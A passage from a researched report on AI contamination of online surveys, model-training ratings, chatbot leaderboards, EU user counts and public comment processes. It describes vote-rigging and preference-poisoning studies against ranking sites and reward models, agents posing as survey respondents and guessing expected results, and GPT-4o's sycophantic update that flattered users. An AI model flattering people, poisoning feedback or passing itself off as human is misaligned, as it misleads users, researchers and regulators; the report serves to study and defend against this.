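| 45%, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* | Prolific participants in a pilot study | Copying or pasting on one page |
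| 11.3%, Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific workers | Saying they have ever used AI on a study |
| 6.0%, Zhang and colleagues | Prolific respondents to one survey | Failing any of five tests |
| 1.0%, Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | ChatGPT helped with an answer |
| 1% or less, Gordon and colleagues | Respondents on platforms other than MTurk | Signs of an automated browser |

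The 68.4 percent and the 1.0 percent come from the same people. Someone who has taken 1,700 surveys and used ChatGPT on one counts fully toward the first figure and barely toward the second. A researcher with a finished dataset needs the second kind of figure.

Survey workers have a reason to understate their AI use when asked directly, because they could lose their accounts for it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) found that 73 percent of the Prolific workers it surveyed reported no AI use, while the rest said they used it for minor changes to their language. Sehgal and colleagues checked for understatement by giving some workers a list of statements and asking only how many were true. Some of the lists included an extra statement about AI use, which raises the average count by the share of people it applies to, without revealing anyone's answer. This method put AI use at 14.2 percent, compared with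 11.3 percent from the direct question, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors examining only the text did little better than chance on questionnaires completed by agents.

Surveys with a public link are a different case because no panel has vetted the respondents. In September 2025, Australian researchers opened an online survey about foot care and expected about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they received 32 in the first three weeks, and that the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of them. They had no reliable way to prove it, but a foot care survey doesn't usually attract thousands of people.

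At the other extreme, Pew Research Center (2026) considers polls that recruit offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents. Westwood also thinks address-based samples are probably safe from the kind of attack he describes. A real person on such a panel could still ask a chatbot for help, so random recruitment mainly protects against false accounts.

### Westwood and Frederick against Rothschild and colleagues

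In early 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick published a short reply in PNAS to another group of researchers, with a title that calls AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial". They had audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues then wrote their own reply, which PNAS rejected in May 2026. They posted it online as they had submitted it in February.

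Rothschild and colleagues first object, fairly, that the two papers merge different threats. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but fast typing and pasting could just as well come from a person using a chatbot, so they don't establish that agents have got into a panel.

They also argue that Westwood and Frederick probably overstated the problem, because there is no sign that the two first took the usual steps to discourage or remove AI use. Researchers who take those steps should see less of it. But the payment records that Sehgal and colleagues collected make it doubtful that most researchers do much to prevent AI use, and those who take no precautions will get the higher rate.

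Their third objection is that nobody can check the results because, according to the reply, Westwood and Frederick didn't publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. The same complaint about Westwood's first paper is overstated. He published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a survey, to prevent misuse. So other researchers can repeat his attention checks, but they can't run his complete agent against a real panel's defences.

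In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood had declined to join Gordon's study of the 10 platforms. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't made its detector available to outside researchers. Westwood and Prolific are each withholding a tool the other needs, for understandable reasons, much as ad vendors keep their filters secret. An independent auditor could test the agent against the detector without publishing either.

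Commercial interests are clearest among those who consider the threat exaggerated. Gordon, a co-author of the reply, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild, its lead author, used to advise the company. Both disclose these ties. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human", and its chief executive published an open letter in May 2026 questioning whether the problem was as widespread as people feared (Bradley, 2026, *The AI agent debate in online research*). The reply's other three authors don't work for a panel company. Four of the five also helped write *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), the US polling association's report on AI, so their view carries weight in the profession.

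Westwood is an academic and a founder of the Polarization Research Lab, according to the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). His stake in the question is mainly his reputation, since he has publicly called the threat "potentially existential". Universities, foundations and a state health department supported the low estimate from ChatGPT histories, and its authors declare no competing interests. So the case that few people on Prolific get help from AI doesn't depend on Prolific's own research, though the case that few autonomous agents answer surveys there depends on it much more.

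### Which way do machine answers push a result?

According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that if AI helped with 4.4 percent of responses, one result would rise by 2.3 percentage points. By the bias formula given earlier, the assisted answers must have differed from the others by about 52 points. If the difference were the same but only 1 percent of responses were assisted, the error would be about half a point.

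Pew Research Center used "digital twins", AI respondents built from profile information, to test how closely AI answers resemble human ones. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

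Suppose Republicans and Democrats differ by 40 points on some question, but AI responses attributed to the two parties differ by 70 points. If AI accounts for 4 percent of responses in each party, the survey will show a difference of 41.2 points, which hardly matters. At 40 percent, which is close to the corrected figure for MTurk, it will show a difference of 52 points and make the country look much more divided than it is.

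Tests by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, found similar errors. AI respondents missed the real figures for approval of President Trump and voting intentions by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model (FlowingData, *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025). Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3 percent of people did. The gap between synthetic data and real polls was smaller in November 2026, when synthetic data missed the margins in 14 Senate races by 8.3 points and averages of real polls missed by 6.4 (Verasight, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*).

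These experiments are only a rough guide to how AI agents behave when they pose as human respondents. Pew and Verasight wanted AI respondents that would match the public, but a fraudster only needs answers that pass the checks and can invent whatever kind of person the survey wants. Martherus and colleagues found that when Operator had to give a postcode, it chose Beverly Hills or one of two other famous districts more than 80 percent of the time.

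Machines and dishonest people can also push the same result in opposite directions. Litman's team found that problem respondents on MTurk tend to answer yes, perhaps to qualify for more surveys, which inflates estimates of rare behaviour. A 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, and attempts to replicate it revealed serious problems with the data. But language models tend to give socially desirable answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them, according to research cited in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. If agents replaced the people who tend to answer yes, the estimate of bleach drinking could fall below the true rate.

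AI agents can also distort the results of survey experiments. Westwood gave his agent a well-known study of whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. The agent usually guessed what the researchers expected to find, and its answers showed an effect 22 points larger than the original study had found in people. If 5 percent of respondents were agents like this, the measured effect would be about 1.1 points too large. People who get help from a chatbot may instead make an effect look smaller. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI help with 10 percent of responses would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is what would happen if the assisted answers showed no effect.

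## Can agents distort the ratings that train and rank AI models?

The platforms that supply survey respondents also supply people who judge the output of AI systems. Unlike a false survey answer, which spoils one result, a false rating can affect how a model answers people afterwards. In simulations and small experiments, researchers have changed rankings with a small share of false votes and trained a model to make errors with a larger share of false feedback. They haven't yet shown that AI agents have distorted the ranking or training of a commercial model.

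### From a judgement to a model

Developers get preference data in three main ways. They pay raters to compare answers, they record when users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they use votes from public sites where anyone can compare two models. Suppose somebody asks how to stop eggs sticking to a frying pan and prefers one of two answers. That choice can influence a model in three steps:

1. The developer trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, on many such choices. Training adjusts it until the answers people preferred usually score higher.
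2. The chatbot's model writes answers to new questions, and the reward model scores them.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot's model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

An error in the ratings can spread to questions that no rater saw. If machines posing as raters always choose the longer of two answers about eggs, the reward model may score long answers highly on every subject.

Public voting sites use the same kind of choice to rank models. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like.

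Arena also shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed developers testing unreleased models to get samples of up to 20 percent of the votes. So a vote cast for a ranking may also become training data.

### What user feedback did to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

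OpenAI changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nothing in either account suggests that agents pressed the buttons. But the episode shows that feedback can help change, in a single update, how a widely used model treats people.

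OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The results looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

The test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so behavior that the training had rewarded was likely to score well. False ratings could distort the training and the test in the same direction. An agent has little reason to press a thumbs-up button unless somebody tells it to, but it could distort usage patterns by accident, since one busy agent can send as many requests as a hundred people.

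### How far false votes move a score

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, note that it is used both for ranking models and for training reward models. Each competitor gets a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the version that uses the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

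**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))**

If A's score is 100 points higher than B's, A should win 64 percent of the time. Suppose a fifth of the votes come from machines that choose at random. A wins half of those, so its win rate falls to 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 50, or 61.2 percent. By the same formula, a win rate of 61.2 percent corresponds to a gap of about 79 points instead of 100.

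Now suppose people like A and B equally, but 5 percent of the votes always go to A. A's share rises to 52.5 percent (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 100), and A appears to be about 17 rating points ahead.

Random votes make the gap between two models look smaller, but with enough votes the better model still ranks higher. Votes that consistently favor one model can reverse the order. In the second example, the false votes could put A ahead of a rival that people rate up to 18 points higher.

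As with surveys, collecting more votes only makes the false result look more convincing. A 17-point lead is within the margin of error after 1,000 votes, but not after 10,000.

### Chatbots behind paid raters

Raters paid per judgement can save time by asking a chatbot to make it. The early estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots come from a writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that language models had helped with 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries. The sample was tiny and dates from June 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

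A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a language model. They then tried to prevent it, by randomly dividing 720 workers among nine versions of the task:

| Instructions | Could workers copy the text? | Estimated AI use |
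|---|---|---:|
| No mention of AI | Yes | 27.6% |
| Direct request not to use AI | Yes | 24.0% |
| No mention of AI | No, it was an image | 21.5% |
| Direct request not to use AI | No, it was an image | 15.9% |

The strictest of these versions cut AI use by almost half, but workers directly asked not to use AI left more of the essential information out of their summaries. Preventing copying also removes a useful clue to AI use. In the first Prolific test, the detector flagged 55 percent of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9 percent of the rest. Asking workers afterwards was a poor substitute, because only 11 of the 31 who had left clear traces of AI use admitted it.

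These figures probably overstate AI use among people who rate answers. Summaries are hard to write and chatbots write them well, whereas a careless rater can just click on either answer. The later study of donated ChatGPT histories found that participants had used ChatGPT's help in only about 1 percent of submissions across all kinds of research on Prolific. Raters have more reason to use a chatbot when the answers are long or technical, or when they must also explain their choice.

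Raters who use the same chatbot can do more damage than careless raters, because they will share the chatbot's preferences, while careless raters make different mistakes that partly cancel out. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the summaries flagged as AI-written were much more alike than the others.

Suppose people find models A and B equally good, but 30 percent of raters let a chatbot choose for them, and it picks A 70 percent of the time. A then wins 56 percent of the votes and appears about 42 points better on the Elo scale, although none of the raters was trying to help it.

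### Rigged votes and poisoned feedback

Some people want to help a particular model. A high ranking is good publicity for its developer, and gamblers have money at stake. Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* lists a market, settled by the Arena ranking at the end of 2025, in which 531 people made $447,000 in trades.

In January 2025, two research teams estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Both used a simulation built from about 1.7 million past votes rather than the real site. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), 696 false votes moved the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 moved the fifth-placed model to first. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, but it has always had some.

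The false voter also had to wait for the right model to come up, so the 696 votes took about 45,000 questions. A site is much more likely to notice those questions than the votes alone.

Min and colleagues improved some models' rankings with only hundreds of rigged votes. In a longer run, about 27,000 rigged votes (1.6 percent of all votes) raised one small model 15 places, compared with only one place with ordinary votes.

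The ranking can be fragile even when nobody is cheating. Huang and colleagues found that removing 3 in every 100,000 votes could change which model came first. They looked for the most influential votes, so removing the same share at random would rarely matter. But the result suggests that readers should treat the top models as nearly tied. A smaller ranking called MT-bench was less fragile, probably because it used expert raters and carefully written questions.

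Both teams had warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024. In a note published with the first team's study, the site said it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and captchas.

Logins make cheating more expensive, since each false voter needs an account, but people may vote differently when they aren't anonymous. The researchers also concluded that these defences can't stop someone with enough money to hire voters. Those votes would be worthless even though humans cast them, as with clicks from click farms.

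Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before the site ranks a model. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its data. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic, but not whether a person cast each vote. The policy doesn't mention bots or AI agents as voters.

False feedback can also affect what a model says. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), preference feedback alone caused lasting factual errors when a tenth of the examples were malicious. These errors concerned invented subjects, and supplying a tenth of all feedback to a service with a billion users would be hard. But a small overall share could be concentrated in a few places, as with the fake stars on GitHub.

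### When every user is an agent

Websites also treat people's clicks, posts and comments as implicit ratings of what they like, and recommend more of the same. Researchers can test how well this works for agents on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where only AI agents can post.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested nine ways of predicting which new forums an agent would post in, using a public archive of ten weeks of activity by 175,021 agents. Suggesting the most popular forums worked about as well as the best method. On average, ten suggestions chosen by popularity included 2.3 percent of the new forums an agent went on to use, compared with 1.5 percent for a standard method that learns each user's tastes.

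The personalised method did even worse with agents that had posted or commented at least 100 times, so a lack of posts to reveal their tastes doesn't seem to explain its poor results. It found 0.24 percent of these agents' new forums, while the best method found 0.84 percent. The agents' descriptions of themselves hardly helped either. An agent that described itself as interested in cryptocurrency didn't reliably turn up in the cryptocurrency forums.

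Predictions about human users usually get worse as the data age, because people's interests change. On Moltbook, predictions made four weeks ahead were no worse than those made one week ahead.

If agents like these joined a website for people, their activity could push its recommendations towards whatever was already popular. It could also make a personalised system look worse in tests than it was for the human users. Li and colleagues raise both possibilities but had no website used by both agents and people on which to test them. They could also see only where the agents posted, not what they had read.

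Other agents may behave differently. An agent that shops for someone probably follows that person's tastes more closely than a Moltbook agent whose owner never told it what to like.

### AI judges that everyone knows about

Developers also use AI ratings on purpose. In October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began using a language model to decide whether agents' failed commands were their own mistakes. The model replaced simple rules that sometimes got this wrong. Arena announced the change, warned that many models' scores had shifted, and promised to publish recalculated scores.

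An AI judge isn't necessarily less reliable than a crowd. Huang and colleagues compared rankings based on human votes with rankings based on AI judges, and neither kind was consistently easier to overturn by removing a few votes. But the developer needs to know which ratings came from a machine in order to check them against human ratings, give them less weight, or redo them with a better judge.

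Suppose instead that a developer buys 10,000 human ratings and 3,000 secretly come from a chatbot. The developer can't do any of this, and it has paid human wages for ratings it could have generated itself. It may also take the chatbot's agreement with another AI judge as proof that people agree with that judge. And if the chatbot is one of the models being compared, it has graded its own answers.

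### Why a trained model is harder to correct

Correcting a monthly count is simple once somebody identifies the false records. If 50,000 of a million users turn out to be programs, the company subtracts them and reports 950,000. Correcting a ranking takes a little more work, because the site has to remove the false votes and recalculate every score. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

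A site can sometimes correct a ranking without identifying which votes are false. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one of its formats favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added both tendencies to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimated their size and removed their effect. Similarly, if a site knew that a fifth of its votes were random, it could work back from 61.2 percent to 64 percent and restore the 100-point gap.

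Deleting false ratings from the database doesn't fix a model that has already learned from them, because training has altered the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The developer has to train the reward model again without the false ratings and then repeat the chatbot's training. This requires identifying the individual false ratings, so knowing only that 5 percent of the ratings were false isn't enough.

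The alternative is to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The company noticed the problem within days and still had the previous model, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. But it had to give up the whole update, including changes that had looked beneficial on their own, such as fresher data. If false ratings accumulated for a year, the last unaffected version might be too old to be useful.

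Sycophancy was also easy to notice because it showed up in ordinary conversations. If a model learned from false ratings to recommend one brand of frying pan slightly too often, users would have no reason to complain, and the developer might never look for an earlier version to restore.

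## What happens when regulators count machines as people?

Machines can get into two kinds of official count. The first is the size of an online service's audience, which European regulators use to decide which rules the service must follow. The second is the tally of comments that agencies invite from the public on a proposed rule, which people treat as votes for and against. Bots couldn't have changed the outcome of the best-known European case about audience size, but the problem is worse for public comments. In 2017, even without the help of chatbots, people faked about four-fifths of the comments on one American proposal.

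### Who counts towards 45 million

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing the risks they create for elections and children. They also pay a fee for their supervision. At least once every six months, platforms and search engines have to publish their average monthly user count for the previous six months.

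The legal term is "active recipient", which is broader than a registered user. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) counts both people who only look at listings on a shopping platform and the traders who post them. The document is staff guidance and doesn't bind the Commission. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see results. Where possible, a company should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, but the act gives it no right to track people for this purpose.

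The act addresses bots in recital 77, an explanatory passage at its front that Prighter reproduces. A company may leave out "automated users such as bots or scrapers" if it can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data, but it doesn't have to. Two services with identical traffic can therefore publish different numbers if only one removes its bots. Accredited ad measurement companies, by contrast, must remove general invalid traffic.

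The recital doesn't mention AI agents that act on someone's behalf. A recipient is a person or company that uses the service, so the owner of a shopping agent is arguably a user of every marketplace the agent visits. But someone counts as a user of a search engine only if they have been exposed to its results, and the owner may see only the pair of shoes the agent chose. The Commission has the power to set a more detailed counting method, which could settle whether these owners count.

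### ChatGPT's 159 million

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. Lawyers were still arguing over whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. For the six months to March 2026, the figure was 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

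The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational functions, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's audience.

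About 114 million of the 159 million users, or 72 percent, would have to be machines for the number of people to fall below the 45 million threshold. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, were much closer to the threshold. PPC Land (2026) reports a total of 262.9 million users for the three services, which leaves about 104 million for these two. The smaller one can't have declared more than about 52 million. If 14 percent of those were bots, fewer than 45 million were people. There is no evidence of an error that large, but the Commission relied on the companies' own figures. It is allowed to use other data, as long as it gives the company a chance to respond.

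A company near the threshold has a good reason to look hard for bots. Crossing it brings additional obligations and a supervision fee, as Ten Thije and van Hoboken describe in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*. The same company will usually want to show investors a high number, and it can choose a usage measure that includes agents. Suppose a service has 48 million active accounts in the EU each month, and programs run 4 million of them. The company can truthfully report 44 million users to the regulator and 48 million active accounts to investors.

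OpenAI doesn't appear to have minimised its count, since it declared more than three times the threshold. But outsiders can't check the European figure against its worldwide figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, because the European figure covers monthly use of search and the worldwide one covers all of ChatGPT.

### Eighteen million fake comments

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

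Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to WNKY's *NY AG*. One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The industry's money passed through a chain of companies, much as advertisers' money did on its way to Methbot. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one such chain, in which the industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments sent in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied the details of about 1.4 million people from records stolen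 in a data breach and dumped online. It took about 100,000 more from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC consultation.

The investigators said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but they found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. Three other firms, responsible for 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost.

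The campaign paid about 49 cents per fake comment, or 75 times the price of an ad impression at $6.55 per thousand. In both markets, suppliers were paid for the number of comments or impressions they delivered, and inventing people was cheaper than persuading real ones. But unlike an advertiser who buys a fake impression, a group that buys a fake comment gets much of what it wanted as long as the agency believes a citizen wrote it, so the group has less reason to hire somebody to check. The fraud harms the agency, the people whose names the firms used, and everyone who wrote a real comment.

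### A thousand comments about Medicaid

Many of the net neutrality comments were easy to recognise afterwards because software had made them by swapping synonyms in the same few sentences. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* tested whether comments from a language model would be harder to spot.

In October 2019 the federal government was consulting the public on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. He read 2,082 of the comments it produced and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program then submitted them over about four days. The website seems to have started blocking his computer after 897 comments, but the rest still got through. Weiss's comments made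 up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 the consultation received. He identified all of them to the agency and withdrew them.

Weiss also recruited people on Mechanical Turk to tell the machine comments from the human ones. The 108 who had passed a test on easier examples were right 49.6 percent of the time. They labelled 31 percent of the machine comments and 33 percent of the human ones as machine-written. They spent less than 14 seconds on each comment, and an official who knew Medicaid might have done better. But GPT-2, which wrote the machine comments, was far weaker than any current chatbot.

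### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

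Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. There is stronger reason to doubt that the named senders had agreed to the comments. Several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of forged comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

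Takemura also describes two similar campaigns, and *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports another set of suspicious comments.

| Subject of the comments | Who disowned them? | Did AI write them? |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California heater rules | Three of the five people who replied | The company denies it |
| Bay Area air-quality rules | Ten people | Unproven, though the firm advertises AI tools |
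| North Carolina gas pipeline | People whom two county commissioners wrote back to | Unproven; this was also a CiviClick campaign |
| Energy projects in Ohio | Officials think the comments look fake | Nobody has reported that it did |

Forged comments are well documented, but AI's role in them mostly isn't. A firm that already has a list of names can send the same letter 20,000 times without a language model. AI makes it easy to send 20,000 different letters, which are harder to recognise as a single campaign.

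The evidence of AI use is clearer in ordinary correspondence. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026) cites a British newspaper report that a senior Labour Party caseworker estimated AI had helped write half the emails the party received. Most of those emails may come from real people with genuine complaints. Researchers have called the mass use of AI to send requests to public bodies "agentic flooding".

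Governments have begun to respond. The South Coast agency is considering a secure website for comments and a check that each sender is human. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering screening out comments that AI may have written. H.R. 9643, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would give agencies a year to set policies on computer-generated and mass comments.

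California has gone further with SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in the legislature, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that it became law in September 2026. The June version excluded AI systems and robots from the definition of "person" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and environmental review. The bill's author cited the South Coast emails as AI-generated, but CiviClick denies that they were.

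### Reasons or votes?

None of this should matter much if agencies do their job. Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who handled public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US agencies must consider the arguments they receive but have no legal duty to consider the number of comments. If 20,000 people send the same letter, the agency has one argument to answer, and a good objection from one engineer can outweigh all 20,000 letters. The FCC's decision partly fits this view. By some estimates, more than 99 percent of the probably authentic comments opposed repeal, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway.

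This is a good defence against identical letters, but a weaker one against invented evidence. One of Weiss's machine-written comments was presented as the account of a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho, and described families losing access to their medicines. An official who ignores the number of comments could still take that one seriously, because it appears to report facts. If nobody saw those families, the comment is worthless as evidence, even though its argument might be sound.

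Numbers also influence people who are free to consider them. People inside the South Coast agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly affected the vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie. The consultant behind the campaign said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had an interest in taking credit. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and the consultant says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

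Journalists also report comment totals as a measure of public feeling. In 2026 they cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the government's website showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. Anyone who attached a file could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. An instruction about maintaining one model of Airbus showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. The government removed the question in September 2026 but left the old totals in place. Such gaps can also have an innocent cause, since some agencies post one copy of a mass letter to represent thousands.

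Agencies are also starting to sort comments by opinion. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Officials may want this only to make a large number of comments easier to review, but the result is very close to a vote count.

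Even an agency that cares only about the arguments in comments has to read the comments to find them. If an official needs three minutes per comment, reading 20,000 different comments takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Published comments on US federal rules rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, according to Marcum and Paine, mostly because a few proposals attracted enormous numbers.

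### When AI helps people take part

An agency that rejected every comment written with AI would lose some that it ought to hear. *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that AI can help people draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The committee proposed amendments to protect this use and to ban false claims that a real person had taken part. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers without doing much about fraud.

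The British service Objector reads a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning system while fighting a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. The service may help somebody who can't afford a planning lawyer make a relevant legal point. But the local council could also get hundreds of well-written objections from people who previously wouldn't have sent one.

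Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, thinks this loss of effort is itself a problem. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he says public engagement relies on some friction, because the effort of writing shows an official how much somebody cares. He has a point, but effort also depends on free time, education and health. A night-shift worker who sends two AI-written paragraphs about a bus route may care more than a retired lawyer who sends ten pages.

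Whether the people named on letters to an agency agreed to send them is a better test than who wrote the text. If 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for a letter, read it and send it because they agree with it, the agency has heard from 1,000 people. It has heard from only one client if a firm sends 1,000 AI-written letters under names from a stolen list. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag both sets of letters, and it would miss the forgeries if the firm had paid somebody to write them by hand.

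## Which safeguards work, and which carry over from advertising?

Screening can improve survey data, but no single test has caught every AI agent in independent trials, and some tests remove far more people than machines. Much of what advertising offers is the procedures that accompany screening, such as reporting the cases nobody could classify and keeping records that outsiders can check. These practices suit surveys fairly well but trained models less well.

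### Removing people who don't try

In November 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) uses the results to compare three ways of removing people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect a reward. Only about 1 percent of written answers looked AI-generated, though subtler ones may have escaped notice, so the survey mainly tested these methods against bad human respondents.

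- Trap questions asked about four things that almost nobody has done. One was visiting the International Space Station, which 10 percent of respondents claimed to have done.
- Sentry, a commercial prescreen from CloudResearch, asked a few short questions and examined each respondent's device and browser.
- Voter-file matching asked for a name and address and looked for them in a database of nearly all registered voters.

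| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreen | Voter file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average boost for answers listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump among voters | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

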